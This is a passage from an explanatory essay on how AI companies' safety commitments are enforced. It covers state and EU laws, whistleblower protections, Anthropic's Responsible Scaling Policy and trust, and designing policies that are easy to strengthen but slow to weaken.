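For the example company, a fine of 3% of revenue would be $30 million and a single Californian penalty would be at most $1 million, both far less than the $200 million it would gain from the release. The laws probably do more by making breaches visible, which makes the company more likely to lose the much larger value of being believed. They also make it harder for a company to adopt a policy and ignore it. The law treats the company as an agent that can be at fault, so an official doesn't have to find an employee who intended the breach.

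A company can still decide which of its promises fall under these laws. GovAI notes that Anthropic published a separate compliance framework to meet its legal duties. Anthropic's better-known Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, so the document the public reads most closely may not be legally enforceable. These laws are too recent for us to know whether a company would obey them at great expense.

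### Protection for people who report a breach

Officials can enforce a framework only if they learn that a company has broken it. SB 53 protects employees who tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection doesn't extend to telling a journalist, and it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. At the example company, it would cover the testers but probably not a salesperson who saw the chief executive's emails to customers.

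The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection of its own, though New York's general employment law protects workers who report illegal or dangerous conduct. European protection is broader. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act, and they protect contractors and former staff as well as employees. In limited circumstances they also protect people who disclose breaches publicly.

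Anthropic promises some protections that don't depend on an employee's job. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously, and can send the report to someone other than the officer in charge of the policy. The board receives a summary every quarter. Anthropic also says it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns, and it pays for an outside review of its procedures about once a year. The company could amend these promises along with the rest of the policy.

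Gilbert's account explains why employees might have standing to complain about a breach, and these protections make it less dangerous to do so. The protections are much less useful when a company changes a commitment through the proper procedure. If the board has properly repealed a commitment, a tester who reports the next release has no breach to cite, unless the release is dangerous enough to qualify on its own.

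### When a commitment should not last

Each of these mechanisms would also preserve a bad policy. A company might have committed to a test that measures the wrong thing, or to safeguards that nobody can build. Karnofsky raised the second problem about Anthropic's higher standards. GovAI adds that keeping the old commitment, with its exception for rivals, would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little danger even when they added a lot. GovAI thinks it is better for the company to retreat openly from a promise than to leave it in place and not keep it.

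Fried and Idan Reiter, a doctoral student at Harvard, give an example of a guardian who was too hard to remove. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner, and investors and American states sold Unilever shares in protest. Unilever overrode the directors in 2022 by giving the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream, and later spun off its ice cream business, Gioino reports.

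Fried thinks OpenAI's directors had a similar experience in 2023, when they dismissed Altman and the most safety-minded of them ended up leaving. Fried therefore likes that Anthropic's investors can abolish its trust, because trustees who know that others can remove them will avoid pushing too far. But trustees who fear removal may also give in to investors when a delay becomes expensive, which is when an independent body is most useful.

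Companies can ease this trade-off by making a policy easy to correct but slow to weaken. The example company could let its executives strengthen the policy immediately but require them to wait 120 days before weakening it. The wait would outlast the three months needed to fix the safeguards, so the company could not end the current delay early in response to the two customers' threat. If the danger threshold turned out to rest on a faulty test, the company would lose at most four months. It could reduce that loss by letting outside experts who own no shares in the company waive the wait when they agree that the test is faulty.
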